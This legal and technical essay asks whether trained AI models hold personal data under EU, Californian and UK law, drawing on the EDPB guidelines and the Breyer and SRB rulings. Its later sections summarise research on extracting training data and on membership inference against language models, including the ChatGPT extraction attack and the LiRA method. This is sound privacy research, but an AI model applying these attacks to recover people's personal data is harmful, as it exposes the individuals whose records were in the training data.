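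The weak point is the threshold below which the risk counts as low enough. Before writing its guidance, the CNIL asked companies, associations and researchers how to decide this, and it summarised the 27 responses in its *Questionnaire sur l'application du RGPD aux modèles d'IA* (2025). Five respondents said it was impossible to set a threshold and four said it was possible, for instance through differential privacy or a maximum success rate for attacks. Many doubted the tests themselves, because a successful attack proves there is a risk but a failed one does not prove there is none. None of the respondents had a technical job in information security, so the summary is better evidence of what organisations subject to the rules think than of what testing can do. The respondents are right about failed attacks, though, and the EDPB also says that passing tests shows resistance only to the attacks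 tested.

### Duties for people who train and share language models

Nolte and colleagues argue in a 2025 paper that a language model is personal data if someone can extract personal data from it in a way that makes identifying a person reasonably likely. They think many language models meet this condition, and they describe the bar for avoiding it as very high. They address the paper to machine-learning researchers, who they think have overlooked the implications.

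Nolte and colleagues set a higher bar for anonymity than the EDPB does. They count a model as anonymous only if it is impossible to single out, link or infer anything about a person. Under the EDPB's opinion, a model that meets those three criteria may count as anonymous, and one that misses a criterion gets a thorough evaluation, which it may still pass. Nolte and colleagues also read the opinion as implying that most models trained on personal data are themselves personal data, but the EDPB commits only to case-by-case assessment. The paper's comparison of training with a ZIP file fails because unzipping restores a file exactly, whereas no process restores a training set from a model. The conditional claim still holds after these three corrections, because it requires only that some data about some person be recoverable.

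The duties they derive apply not only to large developers. A company or university is usually the controller for what its employees do, but academic researchers often choose their own datasets and methods, so a lead researcher may be a controller personally. The controller needs a legal ground even for an upload to a public platform such as GitHub or Hugging Face, must make the model resistant to extraction and membership inference, and must complete an impact assessment before the work begins.

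If a controller shares a model without a legal ground and the recipient inverts it, the transfer would probably also count as a data breach and a violation of the duty of security. Nolte and colleagues argue this, following the 2018 paper by Veale, Binns and Edwards, who found the conclusion "relatively shocking" because selling a model instead of the data behind it otherwise protects people's privacy. Fines for the most serious infringements can reach 20 million euros or, for a company, 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. Nolte and colleagues count at least 35 GDPR fines against universities and mention penalties against individual researchers, but these don't show that a regulator has ever fined anyone for sharing a model.

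They suggest that researchers train without personal data where possible, use differential privacy, and filter the model's inputs and outputs, rather than stop their work. They would also rather have lawmakers adapt the duties than have regulators narrow the definition of personal data to avoid them.

### California and the United Kingdom

California has written a version of this view into law. Assembly Bill 1008, which took effect on 1 January 2025, amended the California Consumer Privacy Act, the state's main privacy law. Under the amended Act, personal information can exist in physical formats such as paper documents, digital formats such as text and image files, and "abstract digital formats". The last category includes compressed or encrypted files, metadata, and AI systems "capable of outputting personal information".

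The amendment rules out the argument that a model cannot hold personal information because it consists of weights. A model is still personal information only if the system can produce such information and that information meets the rest of the definition, which is narrower than the GDPR's. The Californian definition excludes much publicly available information, such as what people have lawfully made public themselves, while under the GDPR a fact about a person remains personal data after publication. A model trained on public web pages may therefore contain a great deal of personal data under the GDPR but much less personal information under the Californian act. The act also applies mainly to businesses above certain thresholds, so it leaves out many of the university researchers whom Nolte and colleagues have in mind.

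The position of the UK regulator, the ICO, is closer to the European one. Its *Response to the consultation series on generative AI* (2024) lists as a misconception some developers' claim that their models do not store personal data. ICO guidance had said since 2020 that models can contain personal data, based on model inversion and membership inference. In the response, the ICO added that a generative model may embed training data in a form that lets someone retrieve them, or that discloses them when the developer passes the model on. This matters most for models that anyone can download. The ICO left open when and how often this happens, and called for more research.

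The ICO has since moved from general statements towards expectations of particular companies. On 8 October 2026 it announced that ten AI developers had changed their data practices (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). The same day it set out expectations for developers of generative models on five topics, including models and personal data. Jameson's *Mind the gap* finds the British and European guidance broadly aligned, with differences in practical detail, documentation and special-category data. According to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026), the ICO must also write a statutory code on AI, which will probably not take effect before 2027.

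### Whether the duties make sense for weights

The main objection to this view is that the rights of access, correction and erasure would be hard to apply to a model. These rights all depend on an organisation being able to find a person's data. Respondents to the CNIL's consultation pointed out that linking a model's parameters to a person is difficult and sometimes impossible, that techniques for removing a person's data from a model are immature, and that retraining for each request would be disproportionate. Some concluded that these rights should apply only to the training data.

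The objection does not apply to every duty. A controller can secure the weights, choose a legal ground, assess the risks, report a breach and say where the data came from without locating anyone in the model. Veale, Binns and Edwards thought that knowing where models come from could help in overseeing them. An organisation that buys an invertible model has no contact details for the people whose data it contains, so it could claim that informing each of them would take disproportionate effort. Article 14 of the GDPR would then require it to protect them in other ways, including by making the information public. Buyers might have to publish the source of every such model they acquired, which would let outsiders trace the trade in models.

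The rights of individuals can also work for some models. If a company has cloned a person's voice, that person can ask the company to delete the clone, and the company can delete the whole model without affecting anyone else. These rights are harder to apply when one set of weights reflects millions of people.

The right of access is the easiest to adapt. Nolte and colleagues propose that the controller ask the model structured questions, or let the person suggest some, and repeat them under different settings. Recurring answers are more likely to reflect stored data. The controller would also have to explain that it cannot extract everything, that the model may generate false information, and that the answers are approximations. The procedure would work tolerably for someone with an unusual name, but if the name were common, such as Mia Müller, the controller could not easily tell whom the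 answers described and might send the person facts about someone else.

Correction is harder. When Nolte and colleagues edited the president's name in GPT-J, the model still gave the old answer to a differently worded question, so a controller that corrects one answer cannot assume it has corrected the fact. Complaints against OpenAI allege that it did not ensure the accuracy of personal data in ChatGPT or comply with requests for access and correction.

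The usual substitute for erasing data from a model is a filter that stops the system from giving certain answers. Nolte and colleagues think this may spare some providers from removing the data. There is a precedent in Google's search engine, which filters out links before showing results instead of removing them from its trained model. But the ICO warns developers against assuming that court rulings on search engines apply to generative AI, partly because search engines offer people a working way to have links removed, while generative AI developers have made the equivalent difficult. A filter also doesn't affect copies of the weights that people have already downloaded.

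The strangest result comes from the right to object, under which one person might be able to block every use of a model, because querying it could count as consulting all the data in it at once. Veale, Binns and Edwards consider this reading possible but probably disproportionate, and it is the critics' best evidence that the GDPR's drafters did not have models in mind. An ordinary objection to the use of one's own details in a query would already achieve most of what people want.

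Article 11 of the GDPR relieves a controller of certain duties when it cannot identify the person concerned. The ICO accepts that the article may be relevant to generative AI, but the developer must show that it cannot identify people, and must let them supply more information that would identify them. The ICO's *Engineering individual rights into generative AI models* tells organisations not to use the article to avoid their obligations.

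The campaign group Privacy International draws a much stricter conclusion from the same difficulty. Its *PI response to ICO consultation on data subject rights and generative AI* argues that the major generative models cannot uphold people's rights, and that innovation does not justify permitting technology designed that way. Respondents to the CNIL were more lenient. None wanted retraining after every request, though some thought a provider should never be able to call retraining disproportionate for a smaller model that has demonstrably memorised someone's data and has no filters.

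The middle course is the most convincing. The law can consider cost when it decides what a controller must do in response to a request. If cost instead limited the definition of personal data, duties that work well, such as security and breach notification, would no longer apply, and a patient needs those duties most when nobody can delete her data from the model.

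## The case that the answer depends on who holds the model

The French exemption for well-protected systems already gives the same weights different legal consequences for the hospital that stores them and the clinic that queries them. The relative view of identifiability generalizes this result. On this view, a file is personal data for a holder who could identify the people in it by means reasonably likely to be used, and anonymous for a holder who could not. On the competing absolute view, a file is personal data for everyone if anyone could identify the people in it.

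For example, a university laboratory might have a list of patients with codes in place of names, while the hospital has the key to the codes. On the absolute view, the laboratory must comply with the GDPR because the key exists. On the relative view, it must comply only if it could get the key or identify the patients in some other way.

### Breyer and the IP addresses

Patrick Breyer went to court to stop German federal institutions from storing the IP addresses of people who visited their websites. SCL's *CJEU Ruling on Website Storage of IP Addresses* reports that the institutions kept each address with the date and time of the visit, to prevent cyberattacks and make prosecutions possible. The addresses were dynamic, meaning that a visitor's internet provider changes them from time to time. The institutions could not tell from an address who had visited, but the provider could.

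The German Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's Court of Justice whether such an address is personal data. The EU court ruled that it is, "with respect to the operator" of the website, if the operator has legal means of identifying the visitor with the provider's help, according to the court's press release, *Judgment in Case C-582/14* (2016). For example, an operator under attack can turn to the authorities, who can get the visitor's name from the provider.

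Both camps could cite this ruling. Supporters of the absolute view stressed that data can be personal even when someone else holds the identifying information. But the Court had asked what this particular operator could do. If the law had barred every way of getting the provider's records, the same address would presumably have been anonymous for the website and personal data for the provider.

### SRB and the coded comments

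Nine years later, in *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025), or *SRB*, the Court of Justice of the EU considered data that one organisation had coded and passed to another. In June 2017 the Single Resolution Board, the EU agency for failing banks, placed the Spanish bank Banco Popular under resolution, a procedure in which it wrote down or converted the bank's capital and transferred the shares to Banco Santander. It then invited the former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. They registered with proof of identity and later sent their comments through an online form, which gave each comment a random 33-digit code. In June 2019 the agency sent 1,104 comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which had assessed whether the shareholders and creditors would have fared better in ordinary insolvency proceedings. Deloitte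 received the codes but not the registration data, so only the agency could trace a comment to its author.

Five complaints followed because the agency's privacy statement had not mentioned Deloitte. The agency replied that Deloitte had received no personal data. The European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, disagreed. The agency won in the EU's General Court in 2023, and the Supervisor appealed with the EDPB's support.

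Each side won part of the appeal. The Court rejected the Supervisor's argument that coded data remain personal data for everyone simply because a key exists, since coding may effectively prevent everyone except the controller from identifying the people concerned. The comments could therefore be anonymous for Deloitte if it could neither undo the coding nor identify the authors in other ways, such as by cross-checking the comments against other information. The Court did not decide whether Deloitte met these conditions. It added that the law cannot impose duties that depend on knowing who people are, such as the duty to inform them, on an organisation with no way of finding out.

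The agency nevertheless lost on the duty to inform. When people hand over their data, they must be told who will receive it, so that they can decide whether to go ahead. The agency knew who they were at that moment, and the Court held that only the agency's viewpoint mattered for this duty. A hospital that plans to pass coded letters to an AI company must therefore tell its patients about the company, even if the company could never identify anyone.

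The Court also held that a personal opinion relates to the person who expresses it, with no need to analyse its content, purpose and effect. A forum post about a film that a developer collects from the web therefore relates to its author as well as to anyone it mentions. The case arose under the separate regulation for EU institutions, but the Court interprets that regulation's definition of personal data in the same way as the GDPR's.

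### The draft guidelines on anonymisation

The EDPB adopted the relative view in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), ten months after its side lost the argument about coded data. The draft is dated 7 July 2026, and the public consultation closed on 30 October. Once final, the guidelines will replace the 2014 opinion on anonymisation techniques, according to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026).

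Information is personal data if it relates to a living person and that person is identified or identifiable. If either condition fails for a given holder, the information is anonymous for that holder. Identifying someone means distinguishing them from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently, so an advertiser who recognises the same browser across several websites has identified its user without learning a name.

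Whether data is personal normally depends on whether the holder could identify people from it. If a hospital gives an independent research institute records that do not by themselves identify anyone, and the institute sets its own purposes, the EDPB asks whether the institute could identify the people in them. But if a contractor analyses a retailer's customer records on the retailer's instructions, the records are personal data for the contractor too, because the retailer can identify the customers. Without this rule, controllers could escape the law by outsourcing.

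As in the EDPB's opinion on AI models, the likelihood of identification need only be insignificant. The assessor must consider what a holder could pay someone else to do. The EDPB is wary of the argument that a holder has no motive to identify anyone, because motives change and people also identify others by accident. It assumes that people obey legal prohibitions, but concrete evidence such as weak enforcement or earlier breaches in similar situations can overturn that assumption. A contractual ban does not count as a legal prohibition and can only supplement technical measures.

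In one of the draft's examples, a media company wants to give a local authority data from which the authority could identify people only by using information on the company's servers. The authority obeys the law and will not break into the servers, so the data are anonymous for it. But the company's security is out of date, and foreign hackers who intercepted the data could also reach the servers. The data would be personal for them, so the company decides to improve its security before testing again whether the data are anonymous.

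A controller can run the assessment in two ways. Under the contextual approach, it examines each holder's knowledge and resources separately, but it may overlook something that one of them could do. Under the simplified approach, it ignores the differences between holders and considers whether anyone could identify people from the data. This is easier and safer, but the controller may treat anonymous data as personal. Controllers may combine the two by starting with the simplified approach and switching to the contextual one if they find a possible method of identification. Only the contextual approach reflects the law exactly, so a complainant cannot use the simplified one to prove that data are personal.

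Both approaches use three criteria:

- *No Record Isolation* requires that the data contain no unique combination of values belonging to one person.
- *No Linkage* concerns whether someone could connect the data with information about the same person from another source. Answers to an opinion survey without demographic details would probably pass.
- *No Inference* requires that nobody can draw a "specific and meaningful" conclusion from the data, which means a conclusion about one identifiable person that could affect that person's rights or interests and that does not follow from general knowledge or from data about the population at large.

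As before, data that meet all three criteria are anonymous, and data that fail one need further investigation. The draft has three criteria, as Stephenson Harwood's *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation* (2026) says. Inference was already one of the 2014 criteria, although PPC Land's *EDPB replaces 2014 anonymity test with 3-part framework for ad data* (2026) describes it as a new fourth element. The main change is greater precision. For example, a unique row is now a reason to check whether anyone could single the person out.

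The new definition of inference is the most useful part for machine learning. To find out whether a conclusion about a person comes from that person's record, the EDPB suggests producing the data twice, once with the record and once without it, and comparing what an observer could infer. Suppose a model, given the age of the woman with the broken hip and the date of her fall, gives a 0.90 probability that she has osteoporosis. If a model trained without her file gives 0.88, the answer mostly reflects what is common among women of her age who break a hip. If it gives 0.30, the answer depends on her file. Differential privacy limits the same kind of difference. Retraining a large model for every person would cost far too much, but where the comparison is impossible, a controller may instead show that the conclusion could have come from general knowledge.

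The draft covers AI models only briefly, grouping them with synthetic data as aggregates that represent correlations in the original information. That does not make them anonymous, because an aggregate can relate to an individual if some technique reveals information about that individual. This differs from the Danish authority's comparison of a model to a statistical report. Someone who prompts a model with what they already know about a person and learns something new about that person has drawn an inference. If the inference is also meaningful, the model fails the third criterion. A bank that uses patterns in old loans to predict that a new applicant will default has made no such inference about anyone in the old data.

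The draft also undermines the argument that attacks take too much effort. Most documented techniques already run within a reasonable time on ordinary hardware, according to the EDPB, and AI agents will probably make them cheaper. Success against a single person can be enough. However, a technique fails if its user cannot tell which result is right. In the draft's example, an attacker infers the salaries of a company's staff and gets one right, but cannot tell whose. Language models often mix true statements with invented ones, so whether a given holder has identified anyone can depend on whether they can check the answer.

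### One model in three hands

The EDPB gives no example of one model with several holders, but its rules can be applied to such a case. Suppose the hospital replaces the names in its discharge letters with codes and trains a language model on the letters. The model has memorised one sentence, which says that a woman of 71 who fell on a ferry on 3 March takes medication for depression. Anyone who types the first half of the sentence gets the second half from the model.

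The hospital is the developer and still has the training set. It can feed the opening of every letter into the model, compare the answers with the originals and see at once which are genuine. It also has the key to the codes, so it can name the woman within minutes. The weights are therefore personal data for the hospital, and for a cloud company that stores them on the hospital's instructions. Deleting the training set would change little, because the hospital keeps her medical file for her treatment. A software company that had trained the model and then deleted its only copy of the letters would have much less information with which to identify her. But having the training set would not make the weights personal data if the model had memorised nothing about anyone.

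A customer with query access never receives the weights, so what matters is what the answers reveal. Suppose a clinic in another country uses the model to draft letters. Its staff have never heard of the ferry accident, a filter blocks many prompts of this kind, and the hospital limits the number of queries. Even if the model produced the sentence, the staff probably could not tell whom it described or whether the model had made it up. The likelihood of identification may well be insignificant.

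The woman's insurer is also a customer. It knows her age and has the accident report, so it can type in the date and the ferry and learn about her depression. The hospital may have banned such queries by contract, but under the draft guidelines a contractual ban can only supplement technical measures. The hospital would have to assess what its customers already know, or design the service so that even the insurer could not extract the sentence.

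Once the hospital publishes the weights, anyone can hold the model, including the woman's neighbours, her employer and a reporter who covered the accident. They can prompt it without limit and without the hospital's filters, and a newspaper article may give them her name. In an earlier case about a press release that did not name its subject, the Court examined whether the public could identify the person using the internet. The EDPB concludes from that case that investigative journalists' ability to identify someone also matters. The hospital also cannot rely on most downloaders being strangers to her, because when an organisation gives data to people who can identify the person, the data are indirectly personal data for that organisation too.

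A hobbyist who downloads the weights and knows none of the patients might claim that the weights are anonymous for him. That claim is weak if he can find the newspaper article himself or is likely to pass the weights to someone who can identify the woman. The relative and absolute views therefore lead to nearly the same answer for published weights that contain a memorised sentence of this kind. They differ most for the clinic abroad, where access is narrow and the staff know nothing about the patients.

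### Article 25a and the buyer of training data

The relative view may soon become part of the GDPR's text. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus of November 2025 would have added three sentences to the definition of personal data. According to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, information would not be personal data for an organisation that could not identify the person, even if a later recipient could. The proposal went further than *SRB*, where the Court held that passing data to someone who can identify the people makes the data personal for the sender too.

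The member states removed the new definition. IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* (2026) describes a draft of 20 February 2026 that already omitted it. A working paper of the Council of the EU, where the member states negotiate, instead proposed an Article 29a. It would have moved parts of the recitals on identifiability into the binding text and asked the EDPB for an opinion on pseudonymisation and anonymisation. That proposal seems to have developed into Article 25a of the position that the member states agreed on 21 October, which the Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced.

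According to *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), published by the German news site KIberblick, the article would mean that pseudonymised data are not personal data for a third party that cannot identify the people behind the data. If that third party passed the data to someone who can, the transfer would again be processing of personal data. Anyone who processes the data on a controller's behalf would always remain subject to the GDPR. The EDPB is to explain what pseudonymisation and anonymisation require in practice.

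Suppose an AI company buys 50,000 coded discharge letters from the hospital but has no access to the key. After *SRB*, it can already argue that the letters are anonymous for it. Data Protection Report's *Pseudonymised data could fall outside data protection law* (2025) welcomed the judgment partly for its effect on AI training. Article 25a would let the company rely on a provision of the GDPR instead of a judgment about a bank. If it could not identify the patients, it would need no legal ground for training on the letters and no exception for health data, and it would not have to answer requests for erasure. The hospital would still need a legal ground for the sale and have to tell its patients about it.

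The hard part for the company is showing that it cannot identify anyone. Letters are free text full of dates, places and family circumstances, and a developer of language models may also have millions of news articles to compare them with. If cross-checking identifies the woman on the ferry, it does not matter that the company lacks the key. Even if the company cannot identify anyone, selling the letters to a local insurer would bring them back under the GDPR. Selling a model that reproduces the letters should logically have the same result, but weights are not a coded copy of the letters, and a court might have to decide whether the article covers them.

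Before the article can become law, the European Parliament must settle its position, which KIberblick expects in February 2027, and then agree on a text with the Council and the Commission.

### Objections from privacy advocates and from industry

The main fear on the privacy side is that personal data will lose legal protection when they are passed on. The Supervisor and the EDPB raised this before the Court in *SRB*. They argued that if data can stop being personal when they leave the controller, a controller can put them beyond the law's reach even when the recipient's use puts people at serious risk. The recipient could then share the data, publish them or send them outside the EU without restriction.

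The Court answered that data can be personal data when a recipient passes them on, even if that recipient cannot identify anyone from them. If it cannot be ruled out that the next holder could identify people, for instance by cross-checking, the data are personal data both for that transfer and for what the new holder does with them. This closes the gap in law, but in practice a company that believes its copy is anonymous has no GDPR duty to secure it, to record where it went or to report a leak, so the patient may never learn that a later holder has identified her. The hospital must name the company to her in advance, but this does not tell her who receives the data after that.

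In *The Digital Omnibus*, EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the first Council draft for dropping both the new definition and the Commission's proposed powers over pseudonymised data, but warned that other dangers remained. Article 25a has since brought part of the definition back. Its rule on onward transfer meets some of the original objection, because it follows the Court where the third sentence of the Commission's proposed definition did not.

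The law firm White & Case (2026) blames the broad reading of *Breyer* for forcing businesses to treat large quantities of information as personal data. That is a fair complaint about how people read the judgment, but in *Breyer* the Court asked whether the website operator could identify the visitor, and it relied on that judgment in *SRB* to reject the absolute view.

The new draft guidelines are a mixed result for industry. Slaughter and May's *Anonymous to whom* (2026) finds them less helpful for processors and says they demand more evidence from anyone who relies on a legal prohibition or on a recipient's lack of interest in identifying people. Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026) calls the EDPB cautious but the framework more structured and practical than before. The EDPB can reply that it starts by assuming people obey the law, and that controllers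 need not repeat assessments made under the 2014 opinion. Its simplified approach is a weaker reply, because it saves a controller work only when nobody could identify the people, and in that case the relative view makes no difference. A seller who wants to benefit from the buyer's inability to identify people has to investigate what the buyer knows, and the buyer may be reluctant to say.

Others object to who will interpret the rules. Barczentewicz's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* argued in June 2026 that the Council was handing more power to regulators whose "maximalist readings" had made reform necessary. In *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, the Swedish business confederation Svenskt Näringsliv called the change of course a step in entirely the wrong direction. The task that Article 25a would give the EDPB supports the worry about regulators. But the EDPB's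 guidance does not bind the Court, which ruled against the EDPB on this point in 2025. A company that thinks the final guidelines go beyond *SRB* can also challenge a regulator's decision based on them.

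## How much personal data trained models reveal in tests

The legal positions on trained models depend on what people with access to a model can get out of it. Researchers test this mainly by trying extraction and membership inference. The results vary widely, partly because models differ and partly because researchers count success in different ways.

### Extraction from GPT-2 and ChatGPT

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, recovered training text, including personal data, from GPT-2, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 40 gigabytes of web pages. Many researchers had assumed that large language models leaked very little, because they predicted new text almost as well as their training text. The team could see the probability GPT-2 assigned to any text they submitted, but did not use its weights. They generated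 a large amount of text with the model and looked for samples to which it assigned unusually high probability compared with another measure, such as a smaller model's probability. They selected 1,800 samples and checked them against the training data with OpenAI's help. GPT-2 had memorised 604 of them. With the best combination of methods, 67 of 100 samples were training text. Most of the 604 were news, licences, log files and similar text, but 46 named people outside the news and 32 gave contact details, half of them for private individuals.

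In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested gpt-3.5-turbo, a model behind ChatGPT. At first, only 0.02 per cent of the tokens in 50 million tokens of output belonged to a 50-token passage that also appeared in the researchers' nine-terabyte collection of public web text. Then they found a type of prompt that made the chatbot switch from its conversational style to web-like text, and it emitted training data about 150 times as often. With 200 dollars of queries, they recovered more than 10,000 different passages. They also checked 15,000 outputs for personal details and found memorised ones in 16.9 per cent. That rate applies to a chatbot under attack, so it is weak evidence of what happens in ordinary conversations. The attack did not work on the other commercial models they tried.

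Hamburg's authority thought this 200-dollar attack too laborious to matter. In a less well-known part of the experiment, the researchers took the 1,000 longest passages they knew the chatbot had memorised and gave it the beginning of each. It completed the last 50 tokens exactly in only 3.5 per cent of cases, compared with 75 per cent for a sister model with less training in conversation. A test that used only ordinary prompts in the chat window would therefore have missed more than nine-tenths of the memorised text, which supports the EDPB's insistence on considering direct access to the model as well.

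### Telling memorisation from a good guess

A model's output may match its training data by coincidence, as Hamburg's authority pointed out, so researchers use long passages. In the standard test, described in *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), they give the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from known training data and count a success if it produces the other 50 word for word.

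Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured how the length of the continuation affects extraction rates. They used OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data, so they could check which texts it had seen. They tested it on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before its training cutoff and 5,000 from entries written afterwards. With ten-token continuations, the model reproduced 7.54 per cent of the training passages, but the later passages implied a false-alarm rate of 1.84 per cent, so about a quarter of the apparent extraction was ordinary prediction. With 50-token continuations, the model reproduced only 0.74 per cent of the training passages (37 of them), and the false-alarm rate was close to zero.

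They then tested Llama 3.1 70B, a larger open model from Meta, on four whole books from its training data. They paired each with a later book by the same author and counted a passage as memorised if the model gave it a higher probability than any original passage in the later book. By this measure the model had memorised 68.5 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3 per cent of *The Hunger Games*, 31.3 per cent of *We Were Eight Years in Power* and almost nothing of *Killer Instinct*.

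Much of this memorised text would almost never appear in the model's output. If the model gives a passage a probability of 10⁻²¹, someone would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts per second. Within 100,000 attempts per passage, the researchers could expect to obtain 12.3 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word, or 18.7 per cent if they allowed small differences. Each attempt started with the preceding 50 tokens of the real book, so the person making it already needed the book's text.

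Cooper and colleagues therefore reserve the term "extractable" for text that the model has memorised and that someone can obtain within a realistic budget. This fits the legal test of means reasonably likely to be used, and it gives Hamburg's argument about effort some support. But someone who has the weights can also calculate the probability the model assigns to any given sentence, without repeated sampling. An insurer could compare the probabilities of five diagnoses following a woman's details without generating any text. When there are few possible answers, such a comparison can identify the right one even if it is too improbable to appear in the model's output.

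Tests for personal details can also mislead because the prompts often contain clues to the answer. Anyone who knows a person's name and employer can often guess their work email address, and so can a model that has never seen it. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) repeated earlier tests in 32 languages while controlling for such clues, and the models reconstructed far fewer details. When the prompt held no clues, the success rate was extremely low. The study attributes most reported leaks to the clues. This is a fair correction to tests with such prompts, but it does not explain the telephone numbers that came out of GPT-2 and ChatGPT, since the researchers did not know in advance whose details they would find.

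### Why average accuracy misleads

Researchers long reported the average accuracy of membership inference attacks over a set with equal numbers of training records and other records. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) showed why this hides the danger, using two hypothetical attacks. One is always right about a known 0.1 per cent of users and guesses at random about everyone else. The other is right 50.05 per cent of the time about any user. Both have the same average accuracy, but the second is useless, while the first reveals with certainty whether some people's records were in the training data.

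One simple attack assumes that a record was in the training data if the model makes only a small error on it. Against an image classifier, this attack was right 60 per cent of the time. Among the 1 per cent of images about which it was most confident, it was right only 48 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance. Some images are easy even for models that weren't trained on them, so a small error is weak evidence that an image was in the training data.

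Carlini and colleagues developed a stronger attack, called LiRA, that corrects for this. The attacker trains many similar models, half of them with the record in question and half without it, measures how confident each group is about the record, and checks which group the target model resembles more. The researchers recommend setting the false-positive rate, which is the share of outside records wrongly flagged as training data, at 0.1 per cent or less. They then report the true-positive rate, which is the share of training records correctly flagged. At that setting, LiRA correctly flagged 8.4 per cent of the training images for the same kind of classifier, 27.6 per cent on a harder image task and 1.4 per cent of the sentences in a small language model's training data. The simple attack correctly flagged essentially none of the images.

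Suppose an insurer has 100,000 customers and doesn't know which 1,000 of them are patients whose files trained the hospital's discharge model. The first attack in the table correctly classifies 60 per cent of these patients and 60 per cent of the other customers. The other two attacks use rates that LiRA achieved on the image classifier, so they are only illustrative for hospital data.

| Attack | Patients flagged | Other customers flagged | Share of flags that are right |
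|---|---|---|---|
| 60 per cent accuracy on both groups | 600 | 39,600 | 1.5 per cent |
| 8.4 per cent true positives, 0.1 per cent false positives | 84 | 99 | 46 per cent |
| 2.2 per cent true positives, 0.001 per cent false positives | 22 | 1 | 96 per cent |

The insurer learns almost nothing from the first attack, since 1 per cent of its customers were patients anyway. The last attack misses 978 patients and would score about 51 per cent on an evenly mixed set, but it identifies 22 people as patients almost with certainty. Because of those 22 people, showing that an attack performs poorly on average cannot satisfy the EDPB's test.

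### Membership inference against large language models

LiRA needs many comparison models, and training even one large language model is expensive. For years researchers therefore used weaker attacks on language models, got poor results and could not tell whether the attacks were too weak or membership inference itself did not work on these models. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters on web text and ran LiRA with 128 comparison models for each attack.

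The researchers report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the attack gives a random training text a higher score than a random text from outside the training data. Guessing gives 0.5. When they trained the models in the usual way, with one pass over an amount of text suited to the model's size, the highest AUC was 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters. The largest model's AUC was 0.553. Because AUC is an average, a few texts could still be highly exposed, but the attack did not work well in general.

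Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, went further by controlling which documents a model was trained on. They used OLMo 2 1B, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI, which published the training data and the exact order in which they were used. Banaei and colleagues repeated a 50-billion-token stage of the training and swapped in new documents. They had paired candidate documents of similar length and difficulty, 7,814 pairs in all, and chose one from each pair at random to insert. They used the institute's own model, which was not trained on the inserted documents, for comparison. A real attacker would not have such a model, so the test favoured the attacker.

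Training a model on a document just once left a clear trace on average. Among 4,832 pairs of documents that were new to the model, the one inserted into the training data gained more probability than its partner in 85.4 per cent of cases, and the AUC was 0.767. Yet at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, the main attack identified only 3.8 per cent of the inserted documents. At those rates, if one candidate in 500 had been in the training data, more than 99 per cent of the documents flagged would have been false positives, and if half had been, 79 per cent would have been flagged correctly. A refined score raised the share of inserted documents identified to 8.8 per cent. Attacks that used no comparison model did little better than guessing.

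Two results from the same experiment are less reassuring. When the researchers set a separate threshold for each type of document, they detected 52 per cent of the posts from StackExchange, a question-and-answer site, because such posts are short and formulaic. Collections were also much easier to detect than single documents. With a good comparison model, the test needed only 13 documents from a collection, each paired with a matched outside document, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that the model had trained on the collection. A hospital that suspected a developer of training on its archive would therefore have a far better chance of detecting it than a patient with one letter, provided the hospital could find comparable letters and a comparable model.

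The trace also faded as later training partly overwrote it. Documents inserted early in that stage kept at most 21 per cent of their peak effect by its end. But when the researchers then trained both models further to follow instructions and answer questions, 89 per cent of the average effect remained.

### What raises the risk

*On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) summarises earlier work on extraction under three headings: the model's capacity, how often a text occurs in the training data, and how much context the attacker supplies. The evidence for repetition is the clearest. Banaei and colleagues inserted some scientific papers several times. At a 1 per cent false-positive rate, the attack identified 6 per cent of the papers the model had seen once, 14 per cent of those seen twice, 41 per cent of those seen four times and 79 per cent of those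 seen eight times. These figures are rough because there were only about 100 pairs at each level, but the detection rate clearly rose with repetition.

A model can also memorize text that repeats within a single document. In the GPT-2 experiment, Carlini and colleagues examined a web page that repeated certain links many times. The largest model produced every link that occurred at least 33 times and neither of the two that occurred 17 times. OpenAI had already removed duplicate documents, but this did not remove repetition within a page. Hospital files pose the same risk, since letters about a chronic patient tend to repeat her history at every admission.

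The context in a prompt can affect what a model reveals as much as repetition in the training data. GPT-2 gave 25 correct digits of pi when prompted with the opening digits, and 799 when the prompt also named the number. The insurer with the accident report has a similar advantage over a stranger, because it can give the model more context.

Unusual training records are easier to detect because a model cannot learn them from similar ones. Carlini and colleagues compared attacks on image classifiers, including an older one that made confident guesses only about outliers. Its average accuracy was only 53.5 per cent, but it beat most of the others at a low false-positive rate. Medical histories contain many outliers. *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models* (2026), a study of models trained on electronic health records, warns that a sequence of diagnoses and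 treatments can be distinctive even without a name, and that overall privacy scores may hide leaks that affect only a few patients.

Fine-tuning increases the risk because the datasets are usually small and models are often trained on them for several passes. Hayes and colleagues tested the effect of repeated passes. They trained a model with 44 million parameters for one pass over a full dataset and got an AUC of 0.620. They then trained the same design for two passes over half the data, keeping the total amount of training the same, and got 0.744.

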